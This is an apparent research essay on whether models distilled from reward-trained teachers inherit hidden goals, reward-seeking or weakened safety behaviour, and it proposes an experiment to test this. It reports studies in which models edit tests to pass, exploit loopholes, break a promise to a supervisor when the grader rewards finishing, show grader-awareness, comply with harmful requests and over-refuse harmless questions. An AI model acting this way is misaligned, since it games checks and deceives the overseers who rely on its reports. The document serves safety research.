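Subliminal learning is more likely in R1 than in the smaller students, because R1 shared its starting weights with the model that wrote the examples they all learned from. A trait which that model had picked up from reinforcement learning could have passed to R1 even if the filters removed every visible sign of it. The JustRL teacher and its student in the earlier experiment on on-policy distillation were also versions of one model. Developers who repeatedly train the same base model on the previous version's outputs could carry a trait through several generations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that traits which reached the first student in such a chain faded slowly.

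### What a fresh student leaves behind

Distillation can also leave out some of the teacher's abilities. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) studied unlearning, which tries to remove a dangerous ability from a trained model. Existing methods mostly hide the ability, and a little further training brings it back.

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and another on English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's probabilities on both languages. One student started with the bilingual model's weights, and the other with random weights. Both ended up behaving almost exactly like the English-only model. But when the researchers then trained both students on Korean, the one that had started with the bilingual model's weights learned it much faster than the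 other, which learned it about as slowly as the English-only model.

Two models can therefore give the same outputs but differ in what they could easily do. The student that began with the bilingual model's weights only had to suppress its Korean, which a small change can achieve. The student that began with random weights had to learn everything from the outputs it copied, and matching them didn't require learning Korean.

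The result also held when the teacher was an ordinary unlearned model. Lee and colleagues used three existing methods to suppress Korean, or multiplication and division, and then distilled each model into a student that started from random weights. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and in some cases almost as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted material. The benefit was smaller when the teacher still showed some of the ability. The teacher from one method answered 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems correctly, compared with 1.3% for the teacher from another, and the first teacher's student relearned these operations more easily.

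Starting from random weights takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing the model by distillation. More damage removed more of the hidden ability but required more training. At the strongest setting, this method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute.

A teacher's probabilities can still reveal things its text does not. In an online discussion of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one of the researchers gives the example of a company with data centres in two places, one of them secret. A developer removes every sentence about the secret one. In a harmless sentence about the other, a teacher that knows both will still give the secret location a high probability as the next word, and a student that matches the teacher's probabilities will learn it. Written traces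 would reveal the location only if the teacher wrote it. In another experiment, the researchers made a teacher unlearn how to tell stories about trees, but its student still quickly relearned how to tell them.

DeepSeek's smaller students fall between these cases. They were pre-trained on other text, so they may have dangerous knowledge that R1's traces neither taught nor removed. But they never went through R1's reinforcement learning. If that training gave R1 a goal that never affected its traces, a Qwen or Llama student would not learn the goal from their visible content and could acquire it only through the weak subliminal channel.

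### Whether this extends to hidden goals

A reader in the same discussion asked whether a student of an aligned teacher would also be aligned. One of the researchers replied that the results weakly suggest that aligned behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, would transfer and might become more robust. Pre-training may teach a model many characters, some misaligned, and later training selects one. Distillation might then pass on mainly the selected character.

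The researcher was less sure about scheming or a misaligned goal and did not know whether distillation would reliably transfer them, because it is unclear how they develop. Another reply suggested that deception would be harder to remove than a single fact. Deception draws on many skills that a model also needs for harmless purposes, such as working out what other people believe. A student that learns those skills from traces that contain no deception would still have most of what deception requires.

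Knowledge of Korean is also easier to test for than a goal. Lee and colleagues could measure how fast a student relearned the language, but nobody has an equally clear measure of how close a model is to adopting a particular goal. A hidden goal might also influence small choices throughout a teacher's traces, and even a student with fresh weights could then learn from those choices. The argument that distillation leaves goals behind is strongest when the goal affects behaviour only in situations the training data does not cover and the student does not share the teacher's weights. Even then, the researcher warned, misalignment could emerge during later reinforcement learning or other training.

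## What tests show about students' goals and safety behaviour

Two published studies measured goal-directedness, but neither compared students with reward-trained models, so they don't show whether students are less goal-directed. There is better evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes its grader wants, as happened in one training run at OpenAI. Another experiment produced a similar tendency by fine-tuning alone. Distilled models also tend to refuse harmful requests less reliably, though this is weak evidence about whether they have goals.

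### How fully a model uses its abilities

The score that Everitt and colleagues tested on block towers has the formula

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c^*}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]$ is the model's average result, $\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]$ is the average result of acting at random, and the maximum is the best average a model with the same abilities $c$ could achieve.

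Everitt and colleagues estimate the maximum by simulation. In the tower task, a model can measure each block any number of times, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. They first ask the model only to estimate heights, and record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 attempts by a builder who makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. A model scores below 1 if its towers are lower on average than the simulated builder's.

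The models often fell short because they took too few measurements. For a block 8 centimetres tall, a single measurement is typically off by about 0.8 centimetres, while the average of 16 measurements is off by about 0.2. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before going ahead. Urging a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but the model still fell far short of using its abilities fully.

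The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests the score reflects a fairly stable property of a model. The score also differs from ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified set of towers almost perfectly, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so their scores were lower.

These results don't show whether the training method matters. Everitt and colleagues give the names and versions of the eight models but don't say how their developers trained them. They also left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a low score could result from a competing goal. For example, a model that had learned to finish quickly might stop measuring early.

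Reasoning students might well score poorly on such a test. The tower task requires a model to judge how many measurements are enough, and R1's students matched their effort to a problem's difficulty less closely than R1 did. A low score would be evidence of weak goal-directed skill, but it would not rule out a standing goal.

### Evidence from inside a model

Behaviour can also mislead because a model may fail for lack of ability, or behave well because that serves some other aim. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore combined behavioural tests with probes, small models that learn to read information from another model's activations.

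The maze study tested only GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) classifies it as trained directly by reinforcement learning, so the study included no distilled reasoning model. The model had to reach a goal square in text mazes of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, moving one square at a time. Its moves were less often optimal in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task and had not merely learned to favour particular layouts.

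The probes recovered a rough map of the maze from the model's activations, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. They also recovered plans several moves ahead. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this information. Its activations held more about the overall layout and longer plans before it reasoned, and more about the next move afterwards.

Other mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it closer to the key. In another maze, one of two equally short routes contained a useless key, and the model picked it up in 67% of attempts. The model reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key.

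A likely explanation is that keys are usually worth collecting in the games that models read about. A test for standing goals would have the same problem. An agent that gathers spare passwords or computing time may foresee a use for them, or it may be repeating what agents do in its training data. Researchers can help tell these explanations apart by including resources that are plainly useless for the task.

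### Whether reinforcement learning makes models seek reward

Whether a student could inherit a standing goal from its teacher depends partly on whether reinforcement learning gives the teacher one. The most direct evidence concerns reward-seeking, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The definition covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other aim.

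Telling a model what its grader prefers is a poor way to test whether it puts the grader first, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tune two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Neither set describes how models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. If each copy writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader first.

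The grader's taste must conflict with the users', because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it and follow it to please them.

Let $p_1$ be how often the model shows a behaviour when the grader wants it and the other party wants the opposite, and $p_2$ how often it does so when their wishes are reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the logarithms of the odds:

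$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Using odds instead of percentages keeps large shifts visible even when a behaviour is already very common or very rare.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. They compared the model's preference for the grader with its preference for users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader rose during training in all three comparisons. The model's preferences between the other parties changed much less, so it had not simply become more responsive to anything it read. The rise was clear on short Python problems but mixed on realistic agentic coding tasks.

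Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
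| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise much less often after it read that the grader rewarded honesty. When it read instead that the grader rewarded finishing, it broke the promise about as often as it had before reading any documents, so that information did not make it dishonest. Such a model behaves honestly when it expects honesty to score well, so a good result on an honesty test may show only that it recognised what the test rewarded.

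Training that rewarded cheating strengthened the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to train two models until they passed coding tasks by editing the tests. Across the three conflicts involving the grader, this training raised the average shift in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit them.

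The o3 result comes from a single training run and may not hold for other models. A participant in an AI safety course applied the method to the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and reports not finding the effect (vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Højmark and colleagues had to refine their own invented documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, so they warn that a null result can also mean that the documents failed to influence the model.

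A theory of when reward-seeking grows would help to explain such differences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make reward-seeking more likely, because models that track what the grader rewards score well in many environments. Flawed environments also matter. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained in four environments with loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to, although a model can do this without caring about its reward.

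A student could learn to reason about graders from its teacher's traces. Højmark and colleagues report that two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts on tests designed to bring this out. A developer could remove traces that contain such reasoning, but some of it may not appear in the text. They cite an Anthropic finding that Claude Opus 4.8's activations showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

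### Producing the same tendency by fine-tuning

The best evidence that imitation can pass on something like a standing goal comes from models that Højmark and colleagues trained by SFT alone. They built these models to check their method, which required knowing the models' preferences in advance.

They placed gpt-oss-120b in a simulated workspace where documents described the conflicting wishes of the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, and instructed it to serve one of the three. They kept only the runs that ended in the action that party wanted. The model then rewrote its reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction and to present pleasing that party as its own aim. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on the rewritten runs, making one model for each party.

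On short Python problems, each model favoured the party it had learned to please, without being prompted to. When the grader and users were in conflict in the documents, the grader-pleasing model's use of list comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points between the two versions of the documents. The model had copied its aim from traces and applied it to preferences it learned later from a different source. This comes close to supporting Turner's view that reasoning about graders in a student's traces can shape its choices on new tasks.

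The experiment differs from ordinary distillation because every example was chosen to show the same aim, whereas a mathematical trace might rarely or never mention a grader. The teacher and student were also the same model, which makes subliminal transfer possible. Gpt-oss-120b already tended to favour the grader before this training, and the user-pleasing model still slightly favoured the grader over users on three of the four coding tests. Højmark and colleagues think their small dataset probably taught surface patterns rather than deep preferences. Their result therefore shows that SFT can produce reward-seeking behaviour, but not how often typical students acquire it.

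### What distillation does to safety behaviour

Before releasing a model, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests and avoid abusive language. Training a model to reason, whether by imitation or with rewards, can weaken these habits. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned models from the same families. They grouped models fine-tuned on reasoning traces separately from models distilled from stronger teachers, although both kinds learn by imitating written reasoning.

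The fine-tuned group did worst on toxicity, a score for abusive or offensive language. Its average rose from 17.7% to 41.9% under neutral instructions, compared with 31.4% for the models trained by reinforcement learning. When the instructions forbade toxic language, the fine-tuned group scored 40.9%, compared with 20.9% for the models trained by reinforcement learning and 13.5% for the instruction-tuned models.

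Stereotyping, by contrast, rose most in the reward-trained models, especially when a prompt encouraged biased answers without naming a group. On those prompts, the fine-tuned models also gave stereotyped answers more often than the instruction-tuned models (6.9% against 1.8%). But when the prompt named a group, they gave fewer (19.9% against 26.6%). Neither training method was safer on every measure. The comparison also used different models for each type of training, so some of the differences may come from the models or their data.

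After fine-tuning, students can refuse more harmless questions and fewer harmful ones. On a test that asked whether everyday actions were wrong, the fine-tuned models refused 82.7% of ordinary questions, up from 0.5%. Yet distilled models scored only 20% on a safety measure of how well a model resists attempts to obtain harmful answers, while instruction-tuned models scored 80%.

Comparing a student with a model it was not built from can exaggerate how much safety behaviour distillation removes. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) reports a safety score of 0.35 on questions about deception for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But DeepSeek built the student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the student may never have had the safety habits it appears to have lost. The version of R1 that wrote its traces also predated the final round of reinforcement learning,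 which, according to Yamaguchi and colleagues, included a safety reward based on 106,000 prompts. DeepSeek documents no separate safety training for the students.

Jia and colleagues avoided this difficulty by testing a single model, Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode on and off. It scored 0.71 on deception questions with thinking and 0.90 without, so writing out its reasoning made it less safe on these questions. This fits Ren and colleagues' finding that training on traces made students more willing to answer harmful requests.

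Safety training after distillation can restore much of the safety that was lost. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek's student on STAR-1, a set of safe reasoning traces, which raised its average safety score by 0.39. The same data raised the score of an IBM Granite model, which started higher, by only 0.02. R1 had written the STAR-1 traces, so their style probably suited R1's student better. Two other datasets helped the student little or made it worse in some categories. Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 improved safety more consistently than SFT and slightly improved the student's mathematics. The effect of reinforcement learning on safety evidently depends on what it rewards.

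### How one sentence can decide a refusal

Yamaguchi and colleagues examined at what point a reasoning model decides to refuse a request. They gave three distilled models and GPT-OSS-20B 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, generated five reasoning traces for each request, and sampled five answers from each trace. Answers to a request varied much less when they came from the same trace, so the decision often formed during the reasoning.

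In DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student, the decision to comply or refuse often took shape in the first sentence of the reasoning trace. One prompt was a request for help with identity theft. When the trace began with the model trying to "figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the model complied almost every time, with an average compliance score of 0.98. When the model began by noting that "someone is asking me" how to do this, the score was 0.00. The two openings differ little in meaning, but the second presents the question as another person's request.

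The same openings had similar effects on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, with scores of 1.00 and 0.13. The two students had different base models but learned from the same traces, so the traces are a likely source of the pattern. GPT-OSS-20B usually settled on an answer more gradually, but it had also gone through explicit safety training, so the difference may not come from reinforcement learning itself. The sentence-by-sentence analysis used only 32 requests per model, chosen because different traces led to different outcomes.

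### Why weak refusal differs from weak goal-directedness

Refusal tests measure which tasks a model accepts, not how competently it does them or whether it pursues anything without being asked. A student that helps with identity theft when asked may do nothing between requests, and its main danger is misuse by people. A model with a standing goal might still refuse every harmful request, because refusing is compatible with its goal or keeps its developers satisfied.

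If two students accept the same harmful request, the more goal-directed one can be more dangerous because it finds a way round obstacles instead of giving up at the first one. Toxicity and refusal scores therefore don't show whether distilled models are less goal-directed, and a low safety score is not evidence that a student is scheming.

A small change in the opening words of DeepSeek's students sometimes reverses their decisions. This should rarely happen if avoiding harm is a standing goal of theirs, which suggests that the goal is weak or present only in some contexts. Other goals they copied may be just as fragile, but that is a guess, because a habit practised in hundreds of thousands of problem-solving traces could be much sturdier than one that appears in few of them.

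### An experiment that could settle the question

In a decisive experiment, researchers would train one copy of a base model by reinforcement learning, fine-tune another copy on its traces, and test both for standing goals once they were equally capable. Equal capability matters because a stronger model finds more opportunities and carries out more of its plans, so it could score higher on a test of resource-gathering or deception even if the two models had the same goals.

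DeepSeek's work suggests that a student can match its teacher's ability. After SFT on the traces, its 671-billion-parameter base model scored slightly higher than the version that had generated them. If a student scored lower than its teacher, researchers could also compare it with an earlier checkpoint of the teacher that had the same ability. That checkpoint might not have acquired the goal yet, so they would still need to test the finished teacher.

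Two copies alone would leave several explanations open. A fuller design would include these models:

| Model | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Reinforcement learning in varied tasks, some with loopholes | Shows whether rewards produced a standing goal |
| Main student | SFT on the teacher's traces | Shows whether imitation passes the goal on |
| Filtered student | SFT on the same traces without visible signs of the goal | Shows whether the goal depends on what the traces say |
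| Control student | SFT on equally useful traces from a source without the goal | Shows whether long reasoning alone produces the behaviour |
| Student from another base model | SFT on the filtered traces | Shows whether transfer depends on shared starting weights |

The loopholes are meant to make reward-seeking more likely. If the teacher had no standing goal, the students would have none to inherit, and a low score for them would not be evidence about imitation.

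The tests should measure skill and standing goals separately. Researchers could use the block tasks to check that the models use their abilities about equally well on goals set in a prompt, then use invented documents about graders to test for reward-seeking. To test for other standing goals, they could give each model a long series of unrelated office tasks, with notes that carry over and a spare budget of computing time, without mentioning a score. A model that repeatedly spent the budget on one aim nobody had set would be acting on a standing goal. Probes could check whether the student represents that aim in the same way as its teacher.

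Testing a model's goals requires many different settings, because a model can appear to pursue one goal while following something else that accompanied that goal in training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features of the environments drove how the agents' behaviour generalised.

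If the teacher pursued an unrequested goal in 10% of tasks and the student in 5%, the experiment would need about 430 independent trials of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, since chance can affect which habits reinforcement learning strengthens.

If the main student matched its teacher on standing goals while the control student did not, that would be strong evidence that traces carry goals. If the main student matched its teacher only in skill, that would greatly strengthen the case that imitation is a safer method. Researchers should then give both students the same short round of reinforcement learning and test them again, because in *Countdown-Code* the cheating that students had copied was almost invisible until reinforcement learning.

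## Whether distillation can replace reinforcement learning for agents

A developer with access to a strong teacher can often build a capable agent without using reinforcement learning. The field as a whole can't avoid reinforcement learning as easily, because someone has to train the teacher, and the strongest teachers have learned from outcomes. A model trained only by imitation can still be an agent, because a student can copy actions as well as reasoning.

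### Models that skipped reinforcement learning

Alibaba's Qwen3 family shows how far a single developer can go. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of training for the flagship models:

1. SFT on a small set of long reasoning traces.
2. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, which raised the largest model's score on AIME 2024 from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps.
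3. SFT that teaches the model to answer with or without a thinking phase.
4. Reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. In some of them the model uses tools over many turns and gets real feedback from its environment.

Six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, skipped these stages and learned instead from the teachers' written responses, then by on-policy distillation from a flagship model. Yamaguchi and colleagues confirm that the 8-billion-parameter version skipped every reinforcement learning stage. According to Qwen's developers, distillation gave better results than the four-stage process and used a tenth of the GPU hours. It also raised the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 64 attempts, which suggests that the students did more than become more reliable on problems they could already solve.

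Copying solutions to mathematical problems does not make a model good at using tools. On BFCL v3, a test of calling software functions correctly, R1's 70-billion-parameter student scored 49.3%, while Qwen3-32B, a flagship model less than half its size, scored 70.3%. R1 itself scored only 56.9%, so the student's teacher was mediocre at this task, and few of the traces the student trained on went beyond a single question and response. Distilling an agent probably requires traces of agents at work.

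### How developers combined the two methods in 2026

By 2026, several leading developers of open models were using distillation to merge reward-trained specialists into one model. Reinforcement learning in one domain can make a model worse in another, and training on all domains at once makes the training signals interfere with each other. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the solution that the Chinese company Xiaomi used for its 309-billion-parameter model MiMo-V2-Flash. Xiaomi first made a general model by SFT. It then trained separate copies by reinforcement learning, each in one domain, such as mathematics with checked answers or software engineering in an environment where the copy could run code. Finally, the general model attempted tasks from every domain, and the specialist for each task scored the general model's tokens.

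In this recipe the final model learns only from its teachers' scores, so it skips outcome-based rewards, as Qwen's small models did. But its teachers are copies of itself that were trained with rewards. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) also describes the final stage as a reinforcement learning process, so whether Xiaomi replaced reinforcement learning depends partly on how one defines the term.

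DeepSeek made a similar change. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation entirely replaced the stage in which its predecessor had received reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. The student lowers

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}),$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$-th teacher and $w_i$ its weight. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers. It had trained each domain specialist by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning with GRPO, so outcome-based rewards moved to an earlier point in the process and did not disappear.

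*MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the other models trained with several teachers in this way. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026) explains that GLM-5 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 use distillation between training stages to combine abilities or recover those that have degraded. *Kimi K3* (2026) nevertheless attributes the model's robustness over long tasks to reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks.

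NVIDIA combined the methods in another order. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two models that first learned to match a larger model's probabilities on a trillion tokens of text. After that first stage, the larger of the two, Super, went through SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation from several specialists, while Lightning went through only SFT and reinforcement learning. Lightning has 30 billion parameters, as many as the largest of Qwen's distilled models, so at least one developer still uses reinforcement learning at that size.

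### Dependence on a reward-trained teacher

A student's ability usually traces back through its teachers to a model that learned from outcomes. Qwen3's small models learned from its flagship models, whose training began with traces from QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) distils five specialists in images and text into one model, and each specialist finished its training with reinforcement learning in its own domain. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also starts with specialists produced by reinforcement learning, but merges them without gradient training. It runs each specialist on a few hundred problems, records statistics from every layer and solves for the merged weights directly.

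More reinforcement learning for the teacher can also help the student. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) improves Qwen3-8B by using the difference between a 4-billion-parameter model and a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B averaged 40.9% on eight sets of competition problems when that version came from early in the reinforcement learning, and 46.6% when it came from later.

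DeepSeek's researchers expected this dependence to continue. *DeepSeek-R1* says that further progress may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning would also improve the distilled students. The training of the 2026 models is consistent with both predictions.

Without further reinforcement learning, developers could still copy existing teachers and combine several teachers' skills in one student. Such a student sometimes does slightly better than its teachers. For example, MiMo-V2-Flash scored 84.4% on HMMT 2025 after distillation, while its teacher scored 82.6%. Better base models would probably bring further gains. But a task that no teacher can do yields no successful traces, so the first solution has to come from another source.

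### Teachers without reinforcement learning

People could supply those first solutions, but writing them is slow and expensive. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that a model that copies human reasoning can do only as well as its examples and never discovers better ways of thinking that people don't use. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, because a model that had learned from thousands of experts could have a combination of skills that no single expert has, and it could make many more attempts at a problem than a person would.

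Most human records also make poor training data for a student model, because published solutions leave out the exploration that made traces valuable in Ren and colleagues' experiments.

Software projects preserve more of the process. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on 65.4 billion tokens of code repositories, bug reports paired with the changes that fixed them, commit histories, build logs and traces of agents at work. NVIDIA compared versions of the model with and without this stage, giving both the same SFT. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an agent can fix real problems in open-source projects, the score with one set of tools rose from 48.4% to 61.8%. On DeepSWE, a test of longer software tasks, it rose from 6.4% to 10.4%. People wrote much of this kind of material, so models may still have a lot to learn from human records. But the mixture also included agents' traces, and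 the comparison does not separate the effects of the two. NVIDIA still used reinforcement learning afterward.

Human traces would have one safety advantage, because Cohen and Hutter's argument would apply much more directly to a model trained on traces from human experts than to one trained on traces from R1.

A base model could also generate its own traces and keep the successful ones, though repeated rounds of this amount to reinforcement learning. The model must also succeed occasionally, which is hard in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete 50 steps without an error about once in 70,000 attempts. The third stage of Qwen3's training did use a flagship model's own filtered traces, but only after reinforcement learning had made the model good enough to produce them.

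A more practical alternative is to prompt a model that already follows instructions to act as an agent, then use its successful runs as training data. The model may have received some reinforcement learning for general helpfulness, but it needs none on agentic tasks.

### How a student learns to act

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, used such a teacher and called the method Agent Distillation. One example question is what $100 of Apple shares bought in 2010 would have been worth in 2020. A student that has copied plain reasoning must recall the share prices and do the arithmetic without tools, and small models often invent figures; one that has copied an agent can instead look up the prices and run a short program.

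The teacher was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had a Python interpreter and a search tool for a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A prompt told it to work in cycles. In each cycle the teacher writes a thought $z_t$ and an action $a_t$, which is a piece of code, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$, such as a search result or an error message. The method then has four steps:

1. The teacher attempts 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 mathematical problems, once each. Each attempt produces a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations.
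2. The researchers discard attempts that end in a wrong answer.
3. The student trains on the remaining sequences by SFT.
4. In use, the student writes its own thoughts and actions, real tools carry them out, and the student reads the results before continuing. It can take at most five steps.

The loss for one sequence is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(z_t, a_t \mid x, z_{<t}, a_{<t}, o_{<t}).$$

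The observations appear only as context, after the conditioning bar. The student learns to respond to them without learning to write them, because the environment will supply them. Training on the observations as well would train the student to make up search results.

Kang and colleagues added two refinements. The teacher solved fewer MATH-500 problems as an agent (69.2%) than by ordinary step-by-step reasoning (79.2%), apparently because it started calculating too soon. They therefore had it begin each attempt with the first step of an ordinary solution. The students' main weakness was writing code that did not run, so at each step the trained student generates eight actions, discards those that cause errors and takes one with the most common result.

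The table shows average scores on eight tests, four factual and four mathematical. The teacher averaged 46.0% as an agent.

| Student | Agent prompt, no distillation | Copied plain reasoning | Copied agent traces | Copied agent traces, both refinements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.8 | 13.6 | 19.2 | 21.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 7.9 | 21.2 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| 3 billion | 21.2 | 27.7 | 33.6 | 36.6 |
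| 7 billion | 36.5 | 33.5 | 39.9 | 42.6 |

The smallest model could hardly act as an agent before training. After training on at most 3,000 traces, it used tools well enough to beat a model three times its size that had learned only to copy reasoning. The largest student scored higher than its teacher did without tools (39.5%). Plain reasoning worked better on MATH-500, where the 7-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% after training on reasoning alone and 67.8% as an agent with both refinements.

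These students received no reward during distillation, but they are agents in the ordinary sense of the word because each one chooses actions, observes the effects and adjusts. They acquired goal-directed skill, though the smaller ones acquired less of it. Larger students searched more often, while smaller ones tended to rely on the first document they found even when it did not contain the answer. The study does not show whether the students have standing goals, since in every run they spent only a few steps on a question that someone had asked.

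The method still used outcomes, because it kept only traces with correct answers. The teacher also limited how much the students could learn, since it solved only 21.1% of the AIME problems as an agent. Kang and colleagues note that their method does not directly improve a model's core reasoning and suggest reinforcement learning with tools as a next step.

### Software engineering and other long tasks

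Student models match their teachers less closely on longer tasks. Ma and colleagues compared ways of combining three specialists trained with reinforcement learning, all starting from the same 30-billion-parameter model after general SFT. On SWE-bench Verified, the starting model solved 35.8% of the problems and the software specialist solved 51.2%. A student trained by SFT on the specialists' traces solved 45.8%. A developer could gain ten percentage points this way without running reinforcement learning, if someone else had already trained the specialist.

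The next table shows how much of the specialists' improvement each method recovered in each domain. A figure of 100% means the combined model matched the specialist.

| Method | Mathematics | Following instructions | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the specialists' traces | 81% | 101% | 65% |
| On-policy distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 89% | 91% | 84% |
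| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 57% | 98% | 78% |

SFT did worst in the domain that involves acting over many steps. Exposure bias is a likely reason, because an agent's mistakes change its environment. For example, a student that breaks a file its teacher never broke faces a situation that none of its traces covers. If a student makes such a mistake in 2% of its steps, it will finish 90% of five-step tasks without one, but only 13% of hundred-step tasks. On-policy distillation, which largely avoids this problem, closed almost all of the gap.

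The same method worked at a much larger scale. After distillation, MiMo-V2-Flash solved 73.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 67.8% and just below its teacher's 74.2%. On τ²-Bench, which tests agents that use tools while talking to a customer, it scored 80.3%, compared with 79.6% for the teacher. These results are strong evidence that agentic ability can pass from one model to another by imitation. However, the most successful form of imitation requires the teacher to be available throughout training, with access to its probabilities.

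Companies often return at most a summary of a closed model's reasoning and encrypt the rest to prevent distillation. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) calls reinforcement learning the main route to agents that can handle long tasks, and SFT on a stronger teacher's traces the cheaper alternative when such a teacher exists. Its method trains a student that can already reason on the teacher's actions alone, with the student's thinking phase switched off. What the student learns persists when thinking is switched back on. *CoT-Proxy* reports that the actions are enough to transfer the teacher's way of working. If so, companies cannot stop others from copying an agent by hiding its reasoning.

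### Reading the traces before training

The best remaining argument for distillation is that a developer can inspect what the student will learn before training it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces new behaviour during training, and an update may strengthen a bad habit before anyone has seen it. In distillation, the traces already exist when the student's training begins, so the developer can first search them, remove those that contain cheating and check the result. In the Countdown experiment, removing about 190 such traces kept cheating near zero even through later reinforcement learning.

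This argument is most convincing for small datasets. A few people could read all the traces used in Agent Distillation. Reading DeepSeek's 800,000 examples at 250 words a minute would take one person roughly a century of full-time work. A developer with that much data has to rely on automatic filters and samples, and both can miss rare or subtle behaviour. Even someone who read every trace perfectly would not find traits that leave no visible sign.

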